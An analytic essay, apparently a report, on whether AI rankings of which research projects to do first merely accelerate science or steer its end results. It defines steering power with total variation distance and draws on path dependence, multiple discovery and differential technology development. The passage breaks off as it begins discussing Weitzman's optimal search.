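# Whether AI advice on the order of research changes its results or only speeds them up

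## What research-ordering advice is and why it can look neutral

Researchers increasingly ask AI systems what to study first. Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate projects and money for one at a time. Its staff ask an AI system to rank the projects instead of doing it themselves, and they start with the one at the top. If each project takes two years, the one ranked last begins eighteen years after the first.

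Such a ranking can seem to affect only when people learn things, not what they learn. The ten projects are the same in any order. A good ranking brings the useful results forward and a bad one delays them, but after twenty years the laboratory has ten results either way. Whether this is right depends on several assumptions that people who talk about AI and science rarely state.

### How current systems order research

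Many systems use a tournament, in which a large language model picks the better of two proposals at a time and software turns the wins and losses into a ranking. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) asked language models only which of two candidates looked more promising, because the models had proved unreliable at forecasting how well an experiment would score.

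Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a hypothesis-generating system of the same name, which runs an "idea tournament" where software agents hold simulated debates over pairs of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises with every win, and by more when the losing hypothesis had a high rating. In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, a model compares hypotheses on their fit with the research goal, scientific quality, novelty, testability, and how specific a mechanism they propose. The top four in each round are then tested against patient data. The ratings stand for "testing priority", which makes them a clear example of research-ordering advice.

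One drug search closely resembles the example of the laboratory with ten projects. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an AI system of the same name to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The system proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked plan was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear away debris. Robin then proposed 30 candidate drugs for that one test and ranked those too, and the researchers tried the top five. One of the five, a compound that blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, looked promising. A later round of suggestions included ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker that doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, and it did even better.

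Other systems score each proposal. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had four human reviewers and two AI reviewers each score 32 one-page research plans from 1 to 5 on clarity, choice of methods, resource planning and feasibility. Sorting the plans by average score gives an order of work, but that order can depend heavily on who does the scoring. The human reviewers gave human-written and AI-written plans nearly the same average (3.52 and 3.51), while both AI reviewers scored the AI-written plans about one point higher. A funder who sorted by the AI scores would tend to start with AI-written plans.

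Advice can also come in the middle of a project, one step at a time. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models a project's goal, its results so far and two possible continuations, and asked which the project should pursue next. For a project that had built software agents to search biomedical papers, the options were to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as following citations, or to let human experts approve and redirect the agents' decisions. Both are sensible. Across 80 such pairs, between 12.5% and 28.7% of a model's choices changed when the two options were swapped, so some of this advice had little basis in the options themselves.

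AI can also give this advice without being asked. In *OMAKASE*, Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that monitors researchers' project notes. When the notes change, it sends questions to a literature-search system and notifies the researchers by email of concrete suggestions, such as a method to compare against or a hypothesis to revise. Participants said they might not have thought of some of its questions.

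*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. AI advice is further along for smaller decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI use inside the company, describes a test on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic gave a model only the work up to that point and had it propose a next step. A second model, given the outcome of the session, rated the proposal above the researcher's own choice 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the figure does not show that the model has better judgement in general, though it does show that models can already give useful advice about the next step.

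### Basic terms

*Ordering advice* is a recommendation about which research projects to do first, from a list that people could also have ordered themselves. An AI system that adds a project nobody had thought of may obviously change what the laboratory discovers. Several of the systems above both add projects and rank them, and *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) studies what such systems tend to propose. It is harder to tell whether the AI changes the results when it contributes only the order.

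An *end state* is what is known, built and in use at a stated date, such as twenty years from now. The definition includes use because a treatment that patients receive is a different outcome from one described only in an old journal, even if the science behind both is equally good.

*Acceleration* means reaching the same end state sooner. *Steering* means changing which end state people reach, or how likely each one is. Steering can be unintended or beneficial, as when a ranking makes a cure more likely. Advice has *outcome neutrality* if it leaves the probability of every end state unchanged, even if it affects how soon people get there. The next section makes this definition exact.

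Even in the simple case, a good order does not necessarily accelerate the research as a whole. If the laboratory has money for one project at a time and each takes two years, all ten take twenty years in any order. A good order brings some results forward and delays others. The whole list finishes early only if the first results make later projects cheaper, bring in more money, or lead the laboratory to drop a project, in which case it no longer ends up with the same ten results.

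A measured speedup can also hide steering. Foster and colleagues gave an AI agent 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step the agent drafted fifteen candidate programs, a ranking model chose one through a knockout tournament, and only that one ran in full. With this help the agent needed roughly 15 hours to match the average score it otherwise reached in 24. But two quite different programs can get the same score, so the agent did not necessarily reach the same result as it would have without help.

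### The argument for neutrality

The case for treating ordering advice as neutral needs four premises:

1. Everything worth doing on the list gets done in the end.
2. What each project finds, and whether anyone takes it up, does not depend on what came before.
3. What happens in the meantime leaves no lasting mark.
4. People make the final choice, so any remaining effect is theirs.

Therefore, the argument runs, the advice can change when results arrive but not which results people end up with.

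The argument depends mainly on premises 1 to 3 together. If every project gets done, if each yields the same result and reaches the same users whenever it happens, and if waiting changes nothing, then all orders lead to the same end state. If any of the three premises is false, that conclusion no longer follows.

Premise 1, that everything gets done, is sometimes true by design. Kanke had six AI models propose small experiments, five at a time, and rank them. A separate program then attempted all 415, including those ranked last, so that a ranking, in Kanke's words, "states a priority rather than deciding what runs". This was feasible because each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on the machine. The agent that Foster and colleagues studied instead ranked candidates to avoid full runs, and fourteen of its fifteen candidates got none at that step. A laboratory with two-year projects is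 closer to the second case, though other laboratories may take up the projects it leaves. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, said she had noticed that grants come more easily for work that uses AI, and she wondered what research goes unfunded as a result.

Premise 2 has some support. Whether a drug helps eye cells clear debris does not depend on what the laboratory did the year before. Quanta Magazine also reports a case in which two routes led to the same result. The microbiologists José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa gave Google's co-scientist a question about how a type of virus spreads genetic material. They had already answered it in the laboratory but had not yet published the answer. The system returned their hypothesis along with several weaker ideas. If they had asked years earlier,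 they might have reached the same result much sooner.

That is a real example of what acceleration would look like, but Penadés and Costa had already chosen the question, so it is little evidence about the order in which people take questions up. The macular degeneration project is more awkward for premise 2. Robin drew up its list of 30 drugs for the mechanism that had come top in the first ranking, and the results of the first tests shaped the next round of candidates. Whether anyone looked for ripasudil's effect on eye cells depended on these steps, though the effect itself did not. The premise also covers uptake, where order can matter because a treatment that arrives second has to win over doctors who already have one that works.

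Premise 3 concerns the skills, equipment, reputations and careers that build up while the other projects wait. An early success can redirect people even when the result would have come anyway. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, left his program Melvin running overnight, and it found an experimental design that he and his colleagues had failed to find in months at the blackboard. His colleague Robert Fickler saw this as a gain in speed more than in insight. "I felt we could have come up with it as well," he told Quanta Magazine, and added that they hadn't. Fickler may be right about the experiment, but Krenn gave up the traditional laboratory and later founded a group at a Max Planck institute to build artificial scientists. One career proves little, and Krenn might have gone that way regardless.

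Premise 4, by contrast, allows that the order may matter but attributes the effect to the people who chose it. Google DeepMind attaches a similar note to its system, saying that "users are responsible for any decisions they make using the outputs". That may be a fair statement about responsibility, but it doesn't settle what caused the decision. Patients are free to refuse a doctor's advice, yet doctors still affect what patients do. Premise 4 is also in tension with the claim that the advice speeds research up. If the staff would have picked the same order without the AI, its ranking saved them at most an afternoon of discussion, so a ranking that brought the important results forward by years must have changed what they picked.

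### An assumption that usually goes unstated

Hardly anyone defends this argument in full. Talk of AI "accelerating" science more often takes its conclusion for granted. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, complains that AI companies, science funders and policymakers seem to treat AI as a "magic accelerant" to sprinkle on science. Google DeepMind hopes to "accelerate the pace of breakthroughs", which leaves open whether they would be the same breakthroughs. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research, and they say this matters partly because a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources. It can, but such waste only delays research, and a poor first choice may also lead a laboratory to do research it would not otherwise have done.

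It would be unfair to attribute the four premises to any of these authors, since none of them asserts that the order of research leaves the end state unchanged. But the usual measures of speed cannot show whether it does. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". (Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.) The wording holds the choice of projects fixed, which is reasonable for measuring productivity, but it means the answers contain no information about whether AI changed that choice. Anthropic reports separately that its staff use AI for work that would not have happened otherwise, which goes beyond doing the same things faster.

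The next section defines the difference between steering and acceleration. The report then tests the four premises against evidence, starting with premise 1, that everything on the list gets done. For premise 2, that results and their uptake do not depend on what came before, it uses the theory of how an early lead can decide which technology wins, along with bandit models, which are mathematical models of repeated choice among options of unknown value. Bandit models also bear on whether people ever return to the options they passed over. The record of early choices in technology and science tests premise 3, that what happens in the meantime has no lasting effect. Premise 4, that any remaining effect belongs to the people who choose, depends on how far researchers follow AI suggestions, whether different systems favour the same directions, and how much influence an adviser keeps when someone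 else makes the final decision.

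## How to tell steering from acceleration

Luck plays a part in research, so the order of a laboratory's projects can influence but not determine what it will know in twenty years. An exact definition of neutrality therefore has to compare the probabilities of different end states.

### Neutrality and steering power

Under any given order of the projects, each end state that might hold on a chosen date, T, has some probability. These probabilities make up the order's distribution over end states. Advice is neutral at T if all the orders the adviser might recommend have the same distribution. Ten projects can be done in 3,628,800 orders, but only those the adviser might recommend matter here.

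Suppose a laboratory has two candidate drugs for one disease and asks an AI system which to test first. If the laboratory tests drug A first, there is a 60% chance that doctors mainly use A at time T, a 30% chance that they mainly use B, and a 10% chance that they use neither. If it tests drug B first, those chances are 40%, 50% and 10%. The distributions differ, so the advice is not neutral.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here it is 20 percentage points, or 0.2, which is the gap for "doctors mainly use A". Adding up the differences for all the end states, ignoring their signs, and halving the total gives the same number:

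½ × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.1|) = 0.2

It is easier to understand with an example of 100 histories that start with drug A and 100 that start with drug B. If we pair each A history with a B history so that as many pairs as possible end the same way, 80 pairs will match and 20 will end differently.

An adviser's *steering power* at T is the largest total variation distance between any two orders it might recommend. It is 0 if the advice is neutral, and 1 if two of the orders can never lead to the same end state. Since people may ignore the advice, this is an upper limit on the advice's effect.

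The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, measured power by a similar subtraction. He imagined asking a student named Jones to read a book over the holidays. If Jones has a 1% chance of reading it whether or not Dahl asks, asking gives Dahl no power over Jones's reading. If a threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99%, Dahl's power is 0.98. Steering power applies the same subtraction to whichever event shows the largest difference. Neither measure depends on intent. If a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, the father influences him, though not in the way he would like. An AI system can also have steering power without having goals of its own.

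The number doesn't reflect how much the end states matter. A shift of 0.2 between two nearly identical drugs counts the same as one between a cure and no cure.

### The date and the description

Whether advice counts as steering or acceleration depends on T, the time at which the end states are compared. After two years, the laboratory with ten two-year projects has finished only one, so any two orders that start with different projects are at the maximum distance of 1. After eighteen years it has one project left, and orders that leave different projects until last still lead to different end states. After twenty years it has finished all ten, and the distance may have dropped to 0. The argument for neutrality does not depend on advice being neutral in the first few years, when hardly any ordering advice is.

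The distance between outcomes can also grow over time. Suppose two orders give the same ten results by year twenty, but the staff become experts in cell culture under one order and in statistics under the other. The end state doesn't include the team's skills, so the advice looks neutral at year twenty. By year thirty the laboratory has spent a decade on the work it is good at, and the advice no longer looks neutral. Anyone who claims that advice is neutral should therefore say at what date, and be wary of generalising to other dates.

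Whether advice counts as steering also depends on how much detail the description of the end states includes. If it includes the date on every paper, each order leads to a different end state, so all advice on order counts as steering. If it records only whether medicine has improved, almost no advice does. Suppose one order led doctors to use one of the two Rho kinase blockers that Robin suggested instead of the other. That would count as steering if the description lists compounds, but not if it lists only drug types.

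Merging end states can lower steering power or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it, because any event that can be stated in coarse terms can also be stated in fine terms. Advice that steers on a coarse description therefore steers on every finer version of it, so someone arguing for steering should use a coarse description. Neutrality on a fine description carries over to every coarser version, so someone arguing for neutrality should use the finest description they can defend. Both should choose their description before they see the results.

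### When early differences fade

Whether a difference between orders lasts until T depends on the kind of process. In *Path Dependence*, the social scientist Scott Page (2006) calls a process *outcome-dependent* if what happens in one period depends on past outcomes or on which period it is. He calls a process *equilibrium-dependent* if its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on past outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the other way round. As Page (2005) observes in an earlier draft, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, history can matter at every moment and still not matter in the long run.

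One of Page's examples is the settlement of the American West. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where others had moved over the previous three years. But people would probably have moved from Ohio to California eventually, even without the gold strike.

Page shows the same thing with an urn that holds one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the *other* colour. If the first ball is maroon, the urn now holds one maroon and two brown, so the chance of drawing maroon next is 33%. If the first ball is brown, that chance is 67%. By the tenth draw the two chances are about 49% and 51%. The first draw never quite stops mattering, but the share of each colour tends to one half whichever came first. (Adding a ball of the *same* colour turns this into the Pólya urn, where early draws have a lasting effect.)

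According to a theorem that Page thinks historians neglect, early differences must fade if a process has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Such a process has only one long-run distribution, so anyone who claims that an early choice has permanent effects must explain which condition fails. Page adds that with very many states the long run may be too far off to be a useful prediction, and twenty years may well be too short to reach it.

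Research fails the third condition because people rarely unlearn a result. But the order of research may still have no lasting effect. A laboratory with ten projects, each either finished or unfinished, has 1,024 possible states. It cannot make a finished project unfinished, but if it keeps going, it will finish all ten in any order.

Page then distinguishes three ways in which the past can matter:

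- In a *state-dependent* process, a fixed, finite set of states captures everything relevant about the past. If a central bank sets its interest rate by current inflation alone, two histories that led to the same inflation rate have the same effect.
- In a *phat-dependent* process, the set of past events matters but their order does not. (The word is an anagram of "path".) Suppose jurors announce their votes one at a time, and each is swayed only by how many have said "guilty" so far.
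- In a *path-dependent* process, the order can matter too, as when jurors also give weight to who spoke first.

Once a laboratory has finished its list, it has done the same set of projects whatever the order. If each project also found the same thing, and later events depend only on that set (phat dependence), the advice is neutral from then on. After completion, the advice can steer research only if later events depend on the order itself, which is path dependence in Page's strict sense, or if the findings depended on the order. Before the list is finished, phat dependence is enough for steering, because different orders have produced different sets of results.

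Page's draft also has a model of something close to advice on the order of research. A decision maker considers proposals one at a time and cannot undo an approval, but can return to a proposal rejected earlier. Page calls a decision rule history-dependent if reordering some list of proposals changes which ones the decision maker approves. Suppose each of three projects loses 5 on its own, but each pair approved together adds 6. In any order, the decision maker rejects the first two, then approves all three on reaching the third, for a total of 18 − 15 = 3. Page proves that when projects only help one another, there is a best rule that does not depend on the order. When projects get in one another's way, for example by competing for money, an early approval can shut out something better.

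Other authors use the terms differently. Jackson and Kollman (2012), in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*, reserve "path dependence" for processes where early conditions continue to matter, which is roughly Page's equilibrium dependence. They contrast these with processes where recent history matters. If research is more like the second kind, a laboratory's last projects before T affect the end state more than its first ones. David (2005), in *Path Dependence*, separates path dependence from lock-in to an inefficient result, since an order can have lasting effects without making anyone worse off.

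### Moving a trajectory and changing its shape

Acceleration also needs an exact definition. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve, v(t), and describes four simple ways to change it. An *advancement* replaces v(t) with v(t + δ), so everything happens δ years earlier. A *speed-up* squeezes the curve sideways, so what would have taken 101 years takes 100. A *gain* raises the whole curve by a fixed amount, and an *enhancement* raises it by a fixed percentage.

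Reordering a list is none of these. An advancement brings everything forward, whereas moving one project from last place to first brings it forward by eighteen years and pushes each of the other nine back by two. Ord grants that real attempts to advance progress would move some areas more than others, with complicated effects on the curve. His separate essay *On the value of advancing progress* (2024) describes favouring some kinds of progress over others as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". Ranking projects is closer to that, but it need not change where we end up.

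Suppose the promoted project yields a treatment worth 100 units a year once finished, and each of the other nine yields a result worth 10 units a year. Having the treatment eighteen years earlier adds 1,800 units, while delaying the other results by two years loses 180. The new order is better by 1,620 units. The two curves have the same height from year twenty onwards, so even neutral advice can be very valuable.

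Ord also mentions picturing a trajectory as a path through a space with many dimensions, such as technological capacity and wisdom. This suits the problem better than a curve of total value, which could not show the difference between two equally good drugs. Accelerating research means following the same path faster, while reordering it means taking a different path, which may or may not arrive at the same place.

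Comparing orders at a fixed date can make acceleration look like steering. Suppose one order takes eighteen years to get through the list, because an early result speeds up the other projects, while another order takes twenty. At year eighteen the faster laboratory has ten results and the slower one has fewer, so steering power is above 0 even if the only difference is speed. We can check by comparing the faster laboratory at year eighteen with the slower one at year twenty, and keeping the two-year gap at all later dates. If the distributions match from then on, the difference was acceleration, but if no fixed gap makes them match, at least part of it was steering.

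Even this test can give a surprising answer, because speeding up a laboratory does not speed up the rest of the world. A vaccine finished a year before an epidemic may lead to a different end state than the same vaccine finished a year after it. Ord finds a similar problem for humanity as a whole, where the value of an advancement depends heavily on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. An advancement would not change when an asteroid hits, but it would make a dangerous technology arrive sooner.

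### Hard cases

Suppose a new order leads to a cure ten years sooner, and the disease kills 50,000 people a year. Doctors use the cure at T under either order, so by the definition of an end state this may be pure acceleration. But up to half a million people survive who would otherwise have died of the disease. If the laboratory had to delay a cure for a second disease to do this, the order also affected which patients survived. Counting survivors as part of the end state would make almost any change to the order of medical research steering by definition. It therefore seems better to leave them out and to remember that "only acceleration" can still save half a million lives. The survivors can also affect later end states, for instance if some go on to do research.

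The definition compares whole distributions rather than averages because two orders can have the same average and still lead to different end states. Suppose that under one order, half of all laboratories use method A at T and half use method B. Under another order, there is an even chance that they all use A and an even chance that they all use B. On average, half of them use A in both cases, but the two orders never lead to the same end state, so the distance between them is 1. If both orders reliably produce an even split, the advice is neutral unless the description records which laboratory uses which method.

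A random order can still steer the results. If the adviser in the two-drug example tosses a coin to decide which drug to start with, the coin favours neither drug, but the order still changes the chance that doctors will mainly use drug A, so steering power is still 0.2. The coin toss can also change that chance compared with what people did before. If the staff would have started with drug A, giving doctors a 60% chance of mainly using it, the coin toss lowers that to 50%.

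Advice sometimes matches what people would have done anyway. Dahl describes a man on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them. A policeman does have power over drivers if he sends them left when they would have gone straight. If an AI system recommends drug A to staff who had already settled on it, the advice changes nothing. The system may still have steering power, because the staff might have followed it if it had recommended drug B.

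Agreement can also mislead about who influenced whom. Dahl imagines a company president whose new policies are all obeyed immediately, but only because the head of sales suggested each one first. Similarly, staff who tell an AI system which project they favour, and then receive a ranking with that project on top, may have influenced the ranking as the head of sales influenced the president.

### What to compare the advice with

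Steering power is a comparison among the adviser's possible recommendations, so it needs no baseline, but measuring the effect of advice actually given requires one. Suppose the chance of a cure by T is 50% if the staff choose the order themselves, 60% if they follow a senior colleague, 40% if they draw lots, and 60% if they follow an AI system. The system then raises the chance by 10 points compared with the staff's own choice and by 20 points compared with drawing lots, but not at all compared with the senior colleague's advice.

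Comparing an adviser's order with a random one helps show whether the adviser favours certain kinds of project. It is a poor way to measure what the advice changed, because few laboratories order their projects at random and even mediocre advice may beat a random order. A human adviser is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace one with an AI system. But finding no difference would only mean that both steer the research to the same place, and both could still have a large effect on it.

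The natural baseline for judging whether AI advice changes the results of research is what would have happened without it, including what other people would have done. Ord points out that a scientific discovery usually brings no permanent gain, because someone else would have made it later. People developed agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so developing it earlier in one of them probably changed only the timing. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses the term *contingency* for the extent to which a lasting feature of the world depends on one agent's decision.

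There may be no definite answer to what the staff would have done without the AI system. They might have argued for a month, copied a rival or asked a different system. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) discuss a related puzzle in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, for the view that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. For advice on research order, it helps to assign probabilities to the orders the staff might have followed without it, and to compare the resulting distribution over end states with the one that follows the advice.

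Those probabilities will be harder to estimate as more researchers routinely consult AI systems, because fewer of them will have recently chosen an order without one. A laboratory can partly establish the baseline by having its staff write down their own order before they ask the AI.

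## Whether everything on the list gets done anyway

A laboratory with ten two-year projects can easily fail to finish them because money runs out, staff leave, or an early success makes the rest look less urgent. Premise 1 of the argument for neutrality is that everything worth doing on the list eventually gets done. This is more plausible for the world as a whole, because other people can take up what one laboratory leaves undone.

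### The case for completion

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. Funding one field instead of another may bring some capabilities sooner. The neglected ones come later, either by an indirect route or once better instruments and understanding have made the direct route easy. Bostrom compares this to pouring sand into a large box, which fills up if you keep pouring, though the piles form in different places depending on where you pour.

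The conjecture could be false even if research never stops. Some capability might be physically possible but out of reach however long people worked on it. That wouldn't count against premise 1, because no order of research would produce the capability. The other possibility Bostrom mentions, that people never develop something they could have developed, would count against it.

Historical evidence that everything on the list gets done anyway comes from discoveries that several people made independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 cases with Elinor Barber. He argued in 1961 that all discoveries are in principle multiple, even those that look like one person's work, because scientists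 who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the project and leave no trace of it.

Later writers were more sceptical. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that many entries on such lists group different inventions under one name. The lists also have a selection problem, since they can't include discoveries that everyone missed.

The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples. On average, two or more people will reach for 264 of the apples, exactly one person will reach for each of another 368, and nobody will reach for the other 368. So people can make hundreds of discoveries more than once and still miss more than a third of what they could have found.

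Merton's counts allow a rough estimate of the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes. Of his 264 multiple discoveries, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. If researchers hit on discoveries at random, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of threes to twos is one third of the average. That makes the average 3 × 51 ÷ 179, or about 0.85 discoverers for each possible discovery, and the share with no discoverer e^−0.85, or about 43%. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who collected 579 multiple discoveries in 1979, also found that chance could explain the distribution of the number of discoverers. The 43% should be treated with caution, because it assumes that every possible discovery attracts equal attention and leaves out researchers who later make the discoveries that were missed. But it shows that a long list of multiple discoveries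 is weaker evidence than it looks that every possible discovery eventually gets made.

Another, more theoretical argument is that only one group needs to develop a technology, so the chance that somebody will rises with the number of groups that could. If 50 laboratories each have a 5% chance of taking up a neglected project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* makes a similar point in support of the conjecture. But the calculation requires the laboratories to decide independently. If all 50 consult the same AI system and it ranks the project last, the chance could be much closer to 5%.

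### How long completion takes, and in how much detail

Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that engineers in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. He also mentions "sleeping beauties", known ideas that wait a long time for investment, such as semaphore systems for long-distance signalling. These cases fit the conjecture, but someone comparing end states after twenty years would have counted each as undone for most of its history.

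The conjecture also concerns only "important basic capabilities", which is a coarse description. Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He considers this objection uninteresting because he cares about whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability it wanted. That is reasonable for his purpose, but a laboratory choosing between two drugs for the same disease is choosing between two ways to get one capability. As the previous section explained, neutrality on a coarse description does not imply neutrality on a finer one.

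Technology bans are a hard test of whether everything gets done anyway, because people are actively trying to leave something undone. Sandberg reviews many attempted bans and finds that none were fully effective. When the US government stopped funding most research on human embryonic stem cells, private funders and individual states kept the field going. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap to develop in small laboratories, people badly want it, and many parties are involved. They work better when the technology needs large, visible facilities or when hardly anyone wants it. Restrictions on human reproductive cloning seem to have worked mainly because demand is so low.

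Cloning may be the closest parallel to a project that advisers rank last. Nobody forbids such a project, but there may be no demand for it either. The claim that everything on the list gets done anyway is most convincing for things that many people want and can afford to try.

### Whether AI shortens the queue

AI could make researchers more likely to finish the list by speeding up the work. The best examples so far come from mathematics, where AI settled several open problems in autumn 2026.

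Suppose AI did the same for the laboratory with ten projects, so that each took two months instead of two years. The project ranked last would then begin after eighteen months instead of eighteen years. The order of the projects would matter much less, at least to someone comparing the results after twenty years.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a proof needs no cell cultures or patients and a computer can check it. The model of AI-guided research in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023), described below, separates proposing hypotheses from testing them. The three economists warn that better hypotheses may bring little benefit without a large investment in testing. They argue in *AI in Science* (2026) that the gains from AI differ greatly by field and stage of research. Biology has plenty of data for AI tools to learn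 from, whereas physics has few anomalies for them to work on.

Computing power is also limited, and an hour spent on one problem is not available for another. Attention is limited too. If results arrive faster than specialists can read them, some will stay unused for a long time, which affects the end state because it includes what people use.

AI can also add projects faster than anyone can finish them. If a compound can include or omit each of 30 chemical building blocks, there are 2^30 possible compounds, or about 1.07 billion. A laboratory that tested a million a year would need more than a thousand years to test them all, and more than a century even if each test were ten times faster. So AI may well complete short lists of well-defined problems but leave most of the long lists it generates untested.

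### What happens while other projects wait

Even someone who fully accepts completion still needs premise 3, that what happens in the meantime has no lasting effect. Bostrom does not claim this. He writes that what happens after people have every important capability may depend on the order in which they developed them, along with other things such as laws, culture and chance. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

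In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended *differential technological development*: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

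In a simplified example, two projects take ten years each. One makes it easy to engineer dangerous viruses, and the other produces a vaccine that would stop any outbreak they caused. Both are finished by year twenty in either order. If the virus project comes first, someone could cause an outbreak that nobody can stop during the ten years before the vaccine is ready. Doing the vaccine project first avoids this period. If the chance of such an outbreak is 2% a year, the chance over the ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

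An outbreak could easily change the end state at year twenty, for example by leading governments to shut down a whole field. A large enough disaster could end all research. Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues, so in this case the order of research affects whether the conjecture applies.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. When they announced the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues said they had also considered the name "responsible innovation sequencing". The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), has yet another name for it. They suggest advancing three kinds of technology ahead of the risky one. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples of each:

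- *Safety technologies* change the risky technology itself, as when locks on nuclear weapons prevent unauthorised use.
- *Defensive technologies* leave it as it is but reduce the harm it does. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Encryption may be the clearest current case. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so organisations including Google and the US National Security Agency are trying to put resistant methods in place first. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. The world might eventually have had both ships and vaccines in either order, but different people would have lived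 in it.

### Nielsen's criticisms

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is sympathetic to the aim but doubts that the category of protective technologies is clear enough to guide funding. People disagree about which technologies protect and which endanger. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first. Nuclear weapons kept for retaliation can devastate another country, yet they exist to prevent nuclear attacks. Some people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others were equally sure that they were dangerous because companies or governments could use them to control people. Nielsen thinks vaccines are probably a safer choice, but an aggressor that has vaccinated its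 own side might be more willing to release a disease.

Nielsen's most telling example is superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth getting early, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people now would consider work on it protective. Advisers ranking projects by safety in 2002 and 2024 might therefore have put superintelligence at opposite ends of the list.

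Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban, like a lock on a house, can be worth having even if it won't stop someone determined. He suggests that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. If he is right, this is also evidence against completion, because commercial potential can depend on public opinion and therefore on earlier events. He also objects that the approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to people who are comfortable with it.

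Sandberg accepts that predictions about which technologies are dangerous are often unreliable. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it to develop stealth aircraft. He thinks prediction works better when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as with nuclear weapons, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

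These are good reasons to doubt that an adviser can find the safest order, but they do little to support premise 3, because the order can affect what happens even if nobody understands how. But most research lists contain no pair like the virus and the vaccine. Ten possible treatments for an eye disease endanger hardly anyone before they are tested. For a list like that, whether the premise holds depends on less dramatic effects, such as which skills and equipment people build up.

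### Why a good search leaves projects undone

In many searches, working through the whole list would waste money. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best way to search when each option costs something to investigate and the searcher will use only one. He represents the options as closed boxes. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals the reward inside, and the searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

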